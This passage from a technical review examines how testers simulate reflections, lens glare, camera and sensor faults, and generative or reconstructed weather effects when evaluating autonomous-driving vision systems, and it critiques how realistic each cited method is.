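The strength of reflections in the scene depends on the angle of the light. Smooth water reflects about 6 percent of the light when the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, but about 65 percent when it is at 4 degrees. The reflection of a low sun in a puddle can therefore be more than half as bright as the sun itself, enough to saturate the sensor or cause its own ghosts. Rough asphalt spreads the reflection into a long streak that is dimmer but covers more of the road. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a set of real images in which sun glare on wet roads hides the road markings.

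A window shows a reflection on top of whatever is behind it. Its two surfaces together reflect about 8 percent of the light that hits the glass head-on. If a sunlit street is 50 times as bright as the inside of a shop, the street's reflection is about four times as bright as the interior. A detector may then find a passer-by twice, once on the pavement and once in the window.

Ray tracing can reproduce both cases if the scene contains everything that should appear in the reflection. Game engines often take a shortcut and build reflections from pixels already on the screen, so these reflections cannot show a car outside the picture or the underside of a car in view. Reflections added to photographs have the same problem, including the flipped street scenes that CascadeRS uses for wet roads.

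In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how reflections affect lane detection. Their benchmark, LanEvil++, has 94 scenes in the CARLA driving simulator and 14 kinds of "illusion", natural patterns that hide or resemble lane markings. Three of these are reflections, from the sun, street lamps and other vehicles. The lamps are white or yellow, like lane markings.

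The team trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 clean images from the simulator and tested them with and without the illusions. Accuracy is the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and counts a lane as found only if more than 85 percent of its points are correct. The table gives the average loss in percentage points, calculated from the seven detectors' results.

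| Illusion | Loss of accuracy | Loss of F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Road damage | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Traffic in the way | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Shadow | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflection | 6.9 | 13.4 |

Shadows, which Zhang and colleagues call the most disruptive illusion, reduced accuracy the most, but reflections reduced F1 score more. The detectors were trained in the same simulator, so a switch from real to simulated images cannot explain these losses. The results do not show whether real reflections would cause similar losses.

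A detector trained only on simulated images from LanEvil++ reached an F1 score of 91.6 percent on real highway images from the TuSimple dataset, compared with 96.8 percent for one trained on TuSimple itself. A hundred people rated the simulated images 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness and real ones 3.98. Both results suggest that the simulated roads look fairly realistic, but neither test assessed reflections separately.

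The team also rebuilt four routes on a miniature road layout and drove small robots along them. In 50 matched frames, one lane detector averaged 71.1 percent accuracy in the simulation and 69.6 percent on the layout. The robot that used this detector completed 32 of 40 runs without illusions and 9 of 40 with them. These results are better evidence than a naturalness rating because they compare the system's behaviour. However, the physical illusions were only shadows and road damage. The agreement cannot carry over to reflections, which depend on much brighter light and on the angle and smoothness of the surface. The averages also do not show whether the detector made its errors in the same frames in both settings.

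### Real glare against simulated glare

Most flare datasets are made to train programs that remove flare. Qu and colleagues trained four such programs on each of five datasets and tested them on 100 real photographs. All four did best after training on FlareX, a dataset of artificial flare. They did worse after training on a dataset of real flare, but that dataset was smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Programs can evidently learn a lot about real flare from artificial flare. But the scores measure how closely the cleaned picture matches a flare-free one, averaged over all pixels, so a small ghost on top of a traffic light hardly affects them.

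Real glare causes trouble for detectors. *GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) contains 2,157 images of American traffic signs in strong sun glare, taken from 33 dashcam videos. Several detectors averaged a mean average precision of only 19.4 percent on these images, and 42.3 percent after training on images with glare. The dataset has no matching images without glare, so the low score may partly reflect unfamiliar signs and cameras. The dataset could serve as a benchmark for simulated glare only if a tester reproduced its cameras and sun positions.

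Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, studied a truck that reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. They compared an image from the CARLA simulator with one from a scale-model truck and concluded that the simulation could not produce reliable results in glare. Their software therefore rates CARLA's fidelity for the system under test as low, and assigns the test to the model truck, when the sun is at most 10 degrees above the horizon and within 10 degrees of a compass direction of 126 degrees.

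The evidence for the rule is weak. The sun stood at 6 degrees in the simulation and 9 degrees in the physical set-up. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, those 3 degrees move the sun by about 50 pixels and move the ghosts too, so they could explain some of the difference between the pictures. Skoglund and colleagues also report no detector scores for either picture. Their caution is still sensible, since game-engine flare does not come from the dock camera's lens, but the comparison does not show how often the simulation would give the wrong test result.

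Laboratory measurements are a firmer basis for checking the optical part of a simulation. ISO 9358 (ISO, 1994) adopted veiling glare and the glare spread function as measures for lenses. ISO 18844 (ISO, 2017), for digital cameras, covers the combined effect of the lens, camera body, sensor and image processing, but sets no limit on acceptable flare. It also has a gap that matters for driving. According to a project description from BSI, the British standards body, the method is not sufficient because flare often comes from a point source shining directly at the camera, inside or outside its view.

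A newer option for car makers is IEEE 2020-2024, a set of image-quality standards for automotive cameras. DXOMARK, a camera-testing company, reports that the standards include its own flare protocol and that its test bench can hold a windscreen as well as the camera. e-con Systems, a camera maker, plots the average and maximum flare in each frame for light arriving along the camera's axis and from the side. A tester could simulate the same lamp at the same angles and compare the curves. A good match would be evidence that the simulated optics are accurate, but the detector would still need to be tested separately.

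A published comparison of one detector under matched real and simulated glare is hard to find, although the necessary photographs are not difficult to take. Imatest shows a snowy street photographed twice, once with the sun shining into the lens and once with the lens shaded. Shading only the lens leaves the light on the street unchanged, so the two pictures differ mainly in flare, although some remained in the shaded one. A tester could add simulated glare to the shaded picture and check whether the detector misses the same objects as in the unshaded one.

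Moving traffic makes it harder to record matching pairs with and without flare. In *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera*, Han, Kong and colleagues (2025) recorded controlled moving scenes twice, first with a filter that causes flare and then without it. They carefully aligned the recordings to produce 150 real pairs. Event cameras record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures, but the same method would also work with ordinary cameras. Because the filter scatters light in a known way, the pairs are a good check on convolution, but they do not test simulations of the ghosts that the lens itself produces.

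## How are faults of the camera itself simulated?

A camera can lose information even in ordinary light if its lens slips out of focus, its pixels fail or its software processes the picture wrongly. A tester has to insert such a fault at the step inside the camera where it would really occur, because every later step changes how the fault looks in the finished picture.

Ceccarelli and Secci (2020), in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, list 26 ways in which a car's front camera can fail. They went through five components: the lens, the camera body, the colour filter over the pixels, the image sensor and the image signal processor. For each fault, they noted which component fails and whether the camera then delivers an altered image or none. Condensation on the lens, for example, alters the image, while condensation inside the body can stop the camera.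 This kind of analysis normally includes a risk rating for each fault, but they left the ratings out because they had no data to make them credible.

They also wrote a program library that adds the faults to photographs from KITTI. They ran six object detectors on the altered photographs, using 130 configurations in all. A library like this makes it easy to compare detectors, but it starts from finished photographs, which no longer contain the noise that the camera removed. It can therefore imitate a missing noise-reduction step only by inventing noise. The list also omits rolling shutter, flickering lamps, faulty compression and delayed frames.

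### Why the point of injection matters

If a pixel collects N electrons on average and has a read noise of r electrons, its combined photon and read noise is √(N + r²) electrons, and its signal-to-noise ratio is N/√(N + r²).

The table shows what this means for a camera with a read noise of 5 electrons, pixels that saturate at 20,000 electrons and a typical gamma curve.

| Electrons from the light | Noise in electrons | Signal-to-noise ratio | Stored value (0 to 255) | Noise in stored levels |
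|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 8 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 8.9 | 23 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 31 | 65 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 186 | 0.8 |
| 40,000 (saturated) | cut off | – | 255 | 0 |

Suppose a program adds noise of 32 electrons to every pixel before the gamma curve. If that is right for the mid-tones, it is almost three times the correct amount where the signal is 100 electrons, and only a third of the correct amount where the signal is 10,000. Adding uniform noise to the finished picture causes a smaller error in the mid-tones, because the gamma curve evens the noise out. But noise of 1 level is less than half of what the darkest areas should have, and it puts speckles in a saturated sky, where a real picture has none.

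The stored value also doesn't show how much light the pixel collected. At night, a pixel may collect only 100 electrons, and the camera may amplify that signal a hundredfold. The stored value is still 186, as in the fourth row, but the noise is about 9 levels instead of 0.8. Demosaicing then spreads each pixel's noise to its neighbours, so the noise in a real night picture forms blotches rather than separate dots.

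*VALERIE22* (2023), a rendered dataset of city streets, adds noise of a single strength before the gamma curve. The paper reports that tuning the sensor model to make the images resemble Cityscapes photographs narrowed the gap between artificial and real images. Tuning a single noise strength can get the average amount of noise right, but not the difference in noise between dark and bright areas.

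A simulator also has to apply exposure errors before it adds noise. If the exposure is a quarter of what it should be, a pixel that would have collected 1,000 electrons collects 250, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 31 to 15. A program that darkens the finished photograph leaves the ratio at 31. The result looks underexposed, but a detector can recover nearly all the detail by brightening it.

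Some evidence suggests that sensor noise matters to vision models. Xie and colleagues also trained a defogging network on SynFog images without simulated sensor noise. A detector scored lower on real photographs defogged by this network than on those defogged by the network trained with noise. Its score fell from 71.5 to 69.5 percent on one set and from 55.5 to 54.7 percent on another. The differences are small, and they concern noise in training images rather than in test images.

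### Faults of the lens

An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light over a disc. The width of the disc in pixels is

c = f · A · |1/s − 1/d|

where f is the focal length in pixels, A is the width of the aperture, s is the distance at which the lens is focused and d is the distance to the object. Suppose a camera with f = 1,000 and an aperture of 3 millimetres should be focused far away but has slipped to half a metre. An object 20 metres away then has a blur of 5.9 pixels, and one 100 metres away has a blur of 6.0. A tester can therefore use the same blur for almost the whole street.

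As with glare, the simulation must blur the true brightness, before any pixel saturates. For example, a headlight might cover one pixel and be 100 times as bright as the sensor's limit. A defocused lens spreads its light over about 28 pixels, each of which still receives 3.5 times the limit, so the headlight becomes a white disc. In a finished photograph, the headlight's pixel has a value of only 255, so blurring the photograph leaves each of the 28 pixels with a value of about 9, and the headlight practically disappears.

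*Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem. The dataset contains 105,500 rendered images of German traffic signs. The program that makes them applies the blur of a particular 35-millimetre lens while each image still has its full range of brightness, then adds later camera effects, including sharpening and demosaicing errors.

Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation*, simulate camera faults for a spacecraft that moves around on a comet. They simulate ageing optics only as blur, applying a filter 3 to 17 pixels wide to the rendered image. To imitate dust on the lens, they add 30 to 100 soft dark spots, each of which lowers the brightness at its centre by 100 to 200 of the 255 levels.

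Real dust on the front of a lens rarely looks like these artificial spots, because it is far out of focus. With an aperture of 3 millimetres, a grain 0.1 millimetres wide blocks only about 0.1 percent of the light from any point in the scene. A grain produces a dark spot only if it sits close to the sensor or is nearly as wide as the aperture. A layer of fine dust on the lens mainly scatters light and lowers the contrast of the whole picture. The artificial spots may therefore hide rocks that real dust would only make fainter.

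Cracks raise the same difficulty. Ceccarelli and Secci say that a scratched lens adds a line to the image and a broken one adds more complicated patterns. A scratch on the front of the lens would usually appear as a soft streak, and would also scatter light from lamps and the sun, so drawing a sharp line across the photograph leaves the rest of the picture too clear.

To simulate a thin film of condensation, a tester can start from the fog equation but must use the same transmission for every pixel, because a film on the lens weakens light from near and distant objects equally. The scattered light also comes from the scene, so the tester has to calculate it from the picture, as for veiling glare. For drops large enough to distort what lies behind them, the tester has to use the same ray tracing as for rain on a windscreen.

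### Faults of the sensor

*Accurate smartphone camera simulation using 3D scenes* (Lyu, Goossens and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes noise that changes with every picture, such as photon noise and read noise, from fixed differences between pixels. Each pixel has its own small offset in the dark and its own sensitivity to light. To simulate a video, a program should generate these fixed differences once and the other noise anew for each frame. If it generated everything anew, a vision system could average several frames and remove noise that would remain in a real video.

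According to Gallon and colleagues, radiation can make a pixel "hot", which means its brightness rises with exposure time even in complete darkness. Pixels stuck at black or white are rarer, at least in the phone cameras that earlier researchers studied. A test that uses only black and white dots therefore misses the most common kind of defect, which gets worse in the long exposures that cameras use in the dark.

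Demosaicing spreads the defect to neighbouring pixels. In the simplest method, a pixel without a red filter takes its red value from the average of its nearest red neighbours. If one red pixel is stuck at its maximum, the pixels beside, above and below it get half of the excess and the four diagonal ones get a quarter, which produces a red patch three pixels wide. Gallon and colleagues include the four direct neighbours but change only their brightness, so their patch has the wrong shape and no colour.

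Their program adds 10 to 150 broken pixels to each image of about a million pixels, and sometimes up to five black or white lines that imitate faults in the readout electronics. They chose these numbers to give an AI model enough examples, not to match the damage expected on a mission. *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data* (2018) describes choosing the strength of camera effects by experiment, within ranges that looked realistic. Such choices are reasonable for training, but the share of failures in a test depends on them, so it doesn't show how often a real camera would cause a failure.

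The position of the defects matters as well as their number. Citing experience from OSIRIS-REx, a NASA mission to an asteroid, Gallon and colleagues say that more than three broken pixels close together can cause errors in detecting objects on the surface.

Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *VisionSIM*, present a simulator for robots that covers ordinary cameras and several other sensors. It first renders a sharp, noise-free scene, then calculates what a particular sensor would record. For an ordinary camera, the brightness of a pixel is

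I = Γ(min(∫ φ dt, FWC) + noise)

Here φ is the rate at which light produces electrons, and the integral adds them up over the exposure. FWC is the full-well capacity, the largest number of electrons the pixel can hold, and Γ stands for all later processing. Because the sensor model is separate from the rendering, a tester can change the exposure or the noise without rendering the scene again. This suits tests that show the same scene with a fault at several levels of severity.

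The program calculates the integral by adding up many frames from within one exposure, which also produces motion blur. With too few frames, a moving car appears as a row of faint copies instead of a smooth blur. VisionSIM saves time by rendering some frames and estimating the ones in between with a neural network. In one test scene, this cut the time from about four hours to four minutes. However, common networks of this kind are unreliable on images with the full range of brightness, which a scene with headlights needs.

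Rolling shutter is another effect of time, and occurs because many sensors read their rows one after the other instead of all at once. If each row takes 20 microseconds, a car that fills 300 rows takes 6 milliseconds to read. If the car is crossing 5 metres ahead at 10 metres per second, it moves 12 pixels in that time in a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so it appears to lean. A renderer can reproduce this by calculating each row, or each narrow band of rows, at its own moment. The program needs the speed of each object, which a single photograph does not provide.

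LED lamps flicker too quickly for people to notice, but a camera with a short exposure can capture them while they are off. If a traffic light switches on for 2 milliseconds in every 10, a 1-millisecond exposure catches some of its light only 30 percent of the time. Most rendered scenes cannot show this failure because their lamps shine steadily. To simulate it, the program has to calculate how much of each exposure overlaps a pulse. Switching the lamp on and off at random in each frame does not reproduce the regular timing of real flicker. At exactly 30 frames per second, this timing repeats every three frames, so an unlucky starting point can make every frame miss the light.

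### Faults of the processor, and missing frames

Several processing faults are easy to simulate because the tester can run the normal step with a wrong setting. For a white-balance error, the program multiplies one colour by the wrong factor. It must do this before applying the gamma curve, because the curve turns a 50 percent excess of red light into a rise of only about 20 percent in the stored red value. Sielemann and colleagues add random errors in both exposure and white balance to their traffic-sign images.

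Sharpening usually works by unsharp masking, in which the program subtracts a blurred copy from the picture and adds back the difference, multiplied by a factor k:

I_sharp = I + k · (I − I_blurred)

Sharpening steepens edges, but too high a value of k draws bright and dark outlines around objects. Sharpening also amplifies noise. With k = 1 and a wide blur, the noise nearly doubles. A program that sharpens a clean picture and adds noise afterwards does not reproduce this amplification.

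Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the 256 levels of an ordinary picture. Suppose a dark coat has 1.0 percent of the maximum brightness and the wall behind it has 1.2 percent. A typical gamma curve stores them as 31 and 34. If the curve fails and the processor stores the brightness unchanged, both round to 3 and the coat's outline disappears. Applying the wrong curve to a finished picture cannot reproduce all such losses, because the picture's values have already been rounded once.

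Compression has to come after the noise as well. JPEG, for example, splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, represents each as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern. If the rounding step is 20, a pattern with a strength of 9 becomes 0, while one with a strength of 11 becomes 20. Compression can therefore erase faint detail and noise together, or turn noise into false texture, but it doesn't affect noise that a program adds afterwards.

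A camera can also deliver no picture, an old one or a late one. Ceccarelli and Secci include a processor that outputs nothing among their camera faults. To simulate this, a program can send a black frame, repeat the previous frame or send no frame, and the vision system may react differently to each. A delay is harder to detect because the picture itself looks normal. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 1.4 metres during a delay of 100 milliseconds, so the picture shows the road from that far back.

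Testing one image at a time cannot reveal the effect of a delay. The images by Gallon and colleagues are unrelated to one another, so they cannot show how a navigation system responds to a frozen picture. Ceccarelli and Secci also injected their faults into the camera of a simulated self-driving car. In such a test, a wrong decision in one frame changes what the camera records in the next.

### Turning a photograph back into raw data

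A tester who has only finished photographs can try to reverse the camera's processing. A program first undoes the gamma or tone curve, then the colour correction and white balance. It keeps only the colour that each pixel's filter would have let through, and converts each pixel's value into an estimated number of electrons. It can then add the fault and reapply the processing.

The photograph already contains noise, so the program should add only the missing noise. Suppose a pixel collected 150 electrons and the tester wants to simulate 100. Scaling the signal down leaves a photon noise of 8.2 electrons, while the correct value is 10. The squares of independent noise levels add, so the program needs to add √(10² − 8.2²), or about 5.8 electrons. If it added the full 10, the total would be 12.9.

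Some information cannot be recovered. The image does not record the true brightness of a saturated lamp, and noise reduction and compression may have removed a distant pedestrian's outline. Rounding to 256 levels also leaves coarse steps in dark areas. For the camera in the table above, one step is about 10 electrons wide at a signal of 100 electrons, almost as large as the noise. Some cameras also brighten dark parts of the picture separately, and no single curve can undo that.

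Even the reversible steps require settings that are often unknown. Jungerman and colleagues used ordinary video to simulate a sensor that counts single photons. Their simulated detection figure was 0.221, compared with 0.229 for the real sensor. They attribute the limited accuracy to the video camera's unknown white balance and brightness response. The average is close, but errors could be larger in the dark or bright parts of the picture.

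### Checks against real cameras

The most thorough check of a simulated ordinary camera compares raw pixel values. Lyu and colleagues tested ISETCam, free camera-simulation software from Stanford, against a Google Pixel 4a phone. They built a box with red and green side walls, measured its lamp and surfaces, and modelled the box on a computer. They compared raw data because the phone's later processing is proprietary, so their results don't cover faults in the image signal processor.

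The lens design was also secret, so the team used a "black box" model from the supplier, which calculates where a ray leaves the lens without revealing the design. They fitted formulas to 128,561 pairs of incoming and outgoing rays. A tester could do the same for a car camera. The formulas can reproduce blur and darkening towards the corners, but not ghosts, because they give only one outgoing ray for each incoming ray.

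Simulated colours matched measured ones to within 8.9 percent after the team corrected for light and charge leaking between pixels. The team fitted the correction and assessed the match on the same 24 colour patches under the same three lamps, so the figure is not an independent test. The simulation was less accurate in the corners of the picture. It predicted that brightness would fall by about 60 percent there, but the measured fall was about 70 percent, probably because the model left out the tiny lenses on top of the pixels. The real corners therefore receive a quarter less light than predicted and have more noise relative to the signal.

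To check the blur, Lyu and colleagues placed charts with slanted edges 0.3 and 0.5 metres from the camera and focused on each in turn. One chart was always out of focus, so this also tested the simulated defocus. They report that the simulation matched the blur and the noise accurately. This is good reason to trust the noise and focus models for a sensor without faults, but it isn't evidence about dust, cracks or broken pixels. Gallon and colleagues don't report a comparison with real faulty images either.

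VisionSIM has been compared with more kinds of device, but not with an ordinary colour camera. Its simulated event camera, for example, came within 1.5 percent of the real count for brightening pixels and within 5.8 percent for darkening pixels. For ordinary cameras, VisionSIM uses a published noise model and does not yet simulate automatic exposure, white balance or focus.

*A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) judges simulated images by comparing how an object detector performs on them and on real images, because pixel accuracy matters only as far as it affects the vision system. This comparison is closer to what a tester needs to know, but the study left noise, distortion and blur for later work.

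Sielemann and colleagues trained a classifier on their artificial traffic signs, and it recognised 98.3 percent of the real signs in GTSRB, a German benchmark, compared with 99.9 percent for a classifier trained on GTSRB. The reverse test is more relevant to safety testing, because the system under test has usually learned from real images. The classifier trained on real signs recognised only 89.4 percent of the artificial ones. The artificial signs may be harder, or they may contain errors that confuse the classifier, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It also tested all the camera effects together, along with the rendered signs and scenery.

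The team varied motion blur separately, using a different classifier trained on GTSRB. As blur increased from none to medium to high, the classifier's robustness score fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and 0.84. The team also calculated how much of the evidence for the classifier's decisions came from the sign rather than the background. That share fell from 0.74 to 0.63 and 0.58, which may explain the failures. However, there were no real photographs of the same signs with matching blur for comparison. Sielemann and colleagues themselves say that test data must meet considerably higher requirements than training data, because testers need to relate effects on artificial images to effects on real ones.

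## Can generative models and reconstructed scenes add a hazard to a real recording?

Programs that calculate fog, rain or glare change only what their formulas cover. A street in computed fog keeps its sharp shadows, and a summer street in computed snowfall has no snow on the ground. A generative model can change the sky, the light and the ground together, but it often also changes the road, the traffic or the pedestrians, which must stay the same in a test image.

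### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Most editing methods that testers use today are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to photographs, and a neural network learns to predict the noise so that the program can subtract it. The program then creates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, often in 20 to 50 steps.

To edit an existing photograph, the program adds some noise to it and then removes the noise again. It usually works on a compressed version of the photograph, a small grid of numbers z:

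z_noisy = √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε

Here ε is random noise, and a ranges from 1 (the photograph is intact) to 0 (only noise is left). The network removes the noise guided by a text such as "a street in heavy snow". Adding a little noise preserves nearly all of the photograph but leaves the snow barely visible. When the program adds enough noise to make the snow convincing, the network redraws much of the street.

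Small objects disappear first, because noise averages out over large ones. Suppose the noise is twice as strong as the difference between an object and its background. The noise averaged over a nearby car that covers 400 positions in the grid is only a tenth of that difference, so the car's shape remains clear. The noise averaged over a distant pedestrian who covers two positions is still 1.4 times the difference, and the network may well replace the pedestrian with snow. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, each position represents 8 by 8 pixels, so a person 100 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels covers only about two positions.

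The tester can also set how closely the edit follows the text. At each step, the network predicts the noise once without the text (ε₀) and once with it (ε_text), and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor g:

ε_used = ε₀ + g · (ε_text − ε₀)

In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) use InstructPix2Pix, a model that changes a picture according to a written instruction. The model has separate settings for the influence of the text and the original image. If the text setting is too high, the road changes shape, and if the image setting is too high, the requested change hardly appears. They chose 10 for the text and 2 for the image.

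ControlNet, an add-on for diffusion models, guides the edit with a map of the edges or distances in the original image. This keeps outlines in place, which is a problem for some hazards. For example, dense fog should hide the outline of a distant pedestrian, but an edge map made from the clear photograph causes the model to draw it.

Inpainting leaves a marked part of the picture unchanged. If the tester marks the road, for example, the model repaints everything else. The road keeps its exact shape but also stays free of the hazard, so a dust storm fills the sky and the verges while the lane markings remain clear.

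*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) blends each edited picture with its source. If the edit has erased a pedestrian, an equal blend brings the pedestrian back at half the original contrast. It also mixes the clear scene into the rest of the picture, which weakens the hazard.

Such precautions are necessary because general-purpose editors can change a street scene drastically. In *WeatherEdit*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three such editors. ControlNet made the pictures look too artistic and altered their content, and TurboEdit, a fast editor, turned pedestrians into reflections in water. In *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (2025), edits for rain, fog, night and snow contained invented content that had to be corrected.

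Edited video can flicker because the edit to each frame starts from random noise. A puddle may appear in one frame and vanish in the next. Driving systems often follow objects from frame to frame, so flicker could make a system lose a car that it would have followed through real rain.

### Rebuilding a drive as a 3D scene

A program can avoid some of this flicker by turning the recording into a 3D model, adding the hazard there and rendering the frames again. A puddle in the model has a fixed place on the road, and a car hides the snowflakes behind it in each camera's view.

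There are two common kinds of model. A neural radiance field is a network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as many semi-transparent blobs, each with its own position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. In both cases, the program adjusts the model until its rendered views match the recorded frames. To find the colour C of a pixel, it goes along the line of sight from front to back and adds up what it meets:

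C = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃c₃ + …

where c is the colour of each sample or blob and α its opacity. A snowflake with a brightness of 0.90 and an opacity of 0.6 in front of a dark coat with a brightness of 0.10 gives 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.58.

Fog is easy to add to a radiance field. If the program fills the empty space between the camera and every object with a uniform density β in the colour of the airlight, the rendering sum becomes the simple fog equation. The model already contains the distances this equation needs, but any error in the reconstruction becomes an error in the fog.

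A reconstruction contains only what the cameras saw, so new reflections in a wet road may have gaps. It also stores the sunlight and shadows of the original day as part of the surface colours. Moving cars and pedestrians are hard to rebuild because each frame shows them in a different place. Adjusting the reconstruction can take up to an hour for one short video, according to *AutoWeather4D* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026).

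### WeatherEdit: explicit particles in a learned background

WeatherEdit uses a diffusion model and a particle simulation. The diffusion model first edits every frame from every camera to change the ground, the sky and the overall tone. The program then builds a Gaussian-splatting scene from the edited frames and adds simulated snowflakes, raindrops or fog as more Gaussians.

Qian and colleagues trained the diffusion model on weather using 1,237 pairs of real images from three driving datasets, a small number for three kinds of weather. Each pair has one picture in normal weather and one in snow, rain or fog, along with a map of what each region shows, so that the model can learn to put snow on trees and water on roads. One of the datasets, ACDC, lacks mild weather, so it gives the model few examples of light fog or the first snow on a road. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving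 Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a review of 91 studies, lists weak results on under-represented data among the common problems.

To reduce flicker, the model compares each frame with the frames before and after it, and the side cameras' images with the front camera's. This lowered the measured difference between successive frames by about 5 percent, from 0.043 to 0.041, and the colour difference between cameras by about 10 percent, from 0.272 to 0.245, so some inconsistency remains.

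The user sets the number, size, colour, opacity and speed of the particles. The program converts these settings into light, moderate and heavy weather, but not into millimetres of rain per hour or metres of visibility. The background is edited separately, so heavier snowfall does not put more snow on the ground.

The program also simplifies the particles' motion. To save computation, it fills only a small box of air with particles, moves the box with the camera and gives each particle a constant velocity within the box. The flakes therefore fall as they would in front of a parked car, without the blur caused by driving through them.

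Qian and colleagues tested WeatherEdit on eight driving scenes, mainly with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how closely pictures and texts match. Such scores have limits, as a method that hardly changed the scene scored highest for preserving its content, at 0.84 compared with 0.75 for WeatherEdit. The study did not test a driving system on the images.

### AutoWeather4D: formulas first, diffusion last

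AutoWeather4D skips the slow reconstruction. For each frame, neural networks estimate maps of surface properties, including distance from the camera, the direction each surface faces, its colour without lighting and its roughness. The program changes these maps, calculates new lighting and passes the video through a diffusion model. The table compares the two systems.

| Part of the image | WeatherEdit | AutoWeather4D |
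|---|---|---|
| Falling rain and snow | simulated particles | simulated particles |
| Fog | simulated particles | formula based on distance |
| Wet ground and lying snow | learned model | changes to surface maps |
| Lamps and headlights | learned model | formulas for each lamp |
| Daylight | learned model | learned model with a chosen sky |
| Final textures | 3D scene built from edited frames | learned model redraws the frame |

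The estimated distances have no unit at first. The program scales them to match 1,000 points measured by a laser scanner or, if there are none, the height of the camera above the road. If the tester enters a height that is 10 percent too large, every distance grows by 10 percent. In fog with an optical range of 100 metres, 19 percent of the light from a pedestrian 50 metres away then gets through, instead of 22 percent.

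For snow, the program builds up a layer on surfaces that face upwards, turns them white and adds 6,000 falling flakes. For rain, it places puddles with a smooth random pattern, as CascadeRS does, but fixes the pattern to the road so that the puddles stay in place as the car moves. It then adds 10,000 drops that fall at realistic speeds.

The drop sizes are less realistic. The program picks diameters evenly between 0.5 and 6 millimetres, so half the drops are wider than 3.25 millimetres. According to the Marshall–Palmer formula, the usual description of drop sizes, less than 1 percent of the drops above 0.5 millimetres are that large in rain of 50 mm/h. The streaks are too thick, and the number of drops does not correspond to a particular rain rate.

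Fog has a physical density setting, but a later step distorts it. After calculating how much light reaches the camera, the program blends in more fog colour "for artistic control". With the standard setting, the share of an object's light that remains is

t · (1 − 0.5 · (1 − t))

where t is the correct share. For an optical range of 100 metres and an object 50 metres away, t is 22 percent, but the object keeps only about 14 percent. That is the correct value for fog with an optical range of 75 metres. At a distance of 100 metres, the same image corresponds to a range of 82 metres, so no single visibility describes it. A tester who needs a severity series should turn the blending off.

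The last stage makes the result look like a camera recording. The program adds noise to the rendered video, and a diffusion model removes it in up to 20 steps, guided by text and by the edges in the rendered video. A strength setting determines where in the 20 steps the program starts. Liu and colleagues use 0.4 because at 0.6 the model turned a black car white. They chose this value by looking at examples, so it does not guarantee that every car and pedestrian is preserved.

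The diffusion model also hides earlier errors. In a very dark recording, the networks estimated the road's surface so badly that the rendered road was covered in jagged highlights, which the diffusion model turned into plausible reflections on a wet road. Liu and colleagues present this as a strength, and it is one for making attractive video. But it means that some reflections in a test video come from sensor noise in the original recording rather than from anything in the street.

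AutoWeather4D removes the original shadows better than the systems it was compared with. In the published examples, WeatherEdit kept hard shadows in fog, rain and snow, and it smeared moving cars. But AutoWeather4D has difficulty with the spray behind vehicles. Liu and colleagues also leave diagnosing failures in driving systems to future work.

### World models that generate the whole drive

Some developers generate entire drives with a world model. Such a model learns a compact representation of an environment and predicts how it will develop, for example as the next frames of a video (Gao, Piccinini and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving*). The tester can ask it for a situation that nobody has recorded.

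In February 2026, Waymo (2026) presented the Waymo World Model, which produces camera images and lidar data. Its examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, and a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. The company claims the model can generate virtually any scene. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo uses the generated worlds to train its driving technology on rare situations.

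Waymo's model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepminds Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Genie 3 learned from a large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data. This training lets the model show situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

The examples cover a wide range, but they are not evidence that Waymo's driving system would behave the same way in a real flood. The rarest cases are also the hardest to check, especially for lidar, because there is little or no real sensor data to compare them with. Ordinary videos show what a flooded street looks like, but not what a laser scanner measures when water reflects its beam away. If Waymo's cars have never recorded a flood, the model has to infer the lidar data from other situations.

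Wayve, a British developer, introduced its world model GAIA-1 in 2023. In *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write that it produces photorealistic driving video from text or sensor data. They also examined ten earlier surveys of test scenarios for automated driving, all of which call validation a major challenge and note the lack of standard measures of a scenario's quality and relevance.

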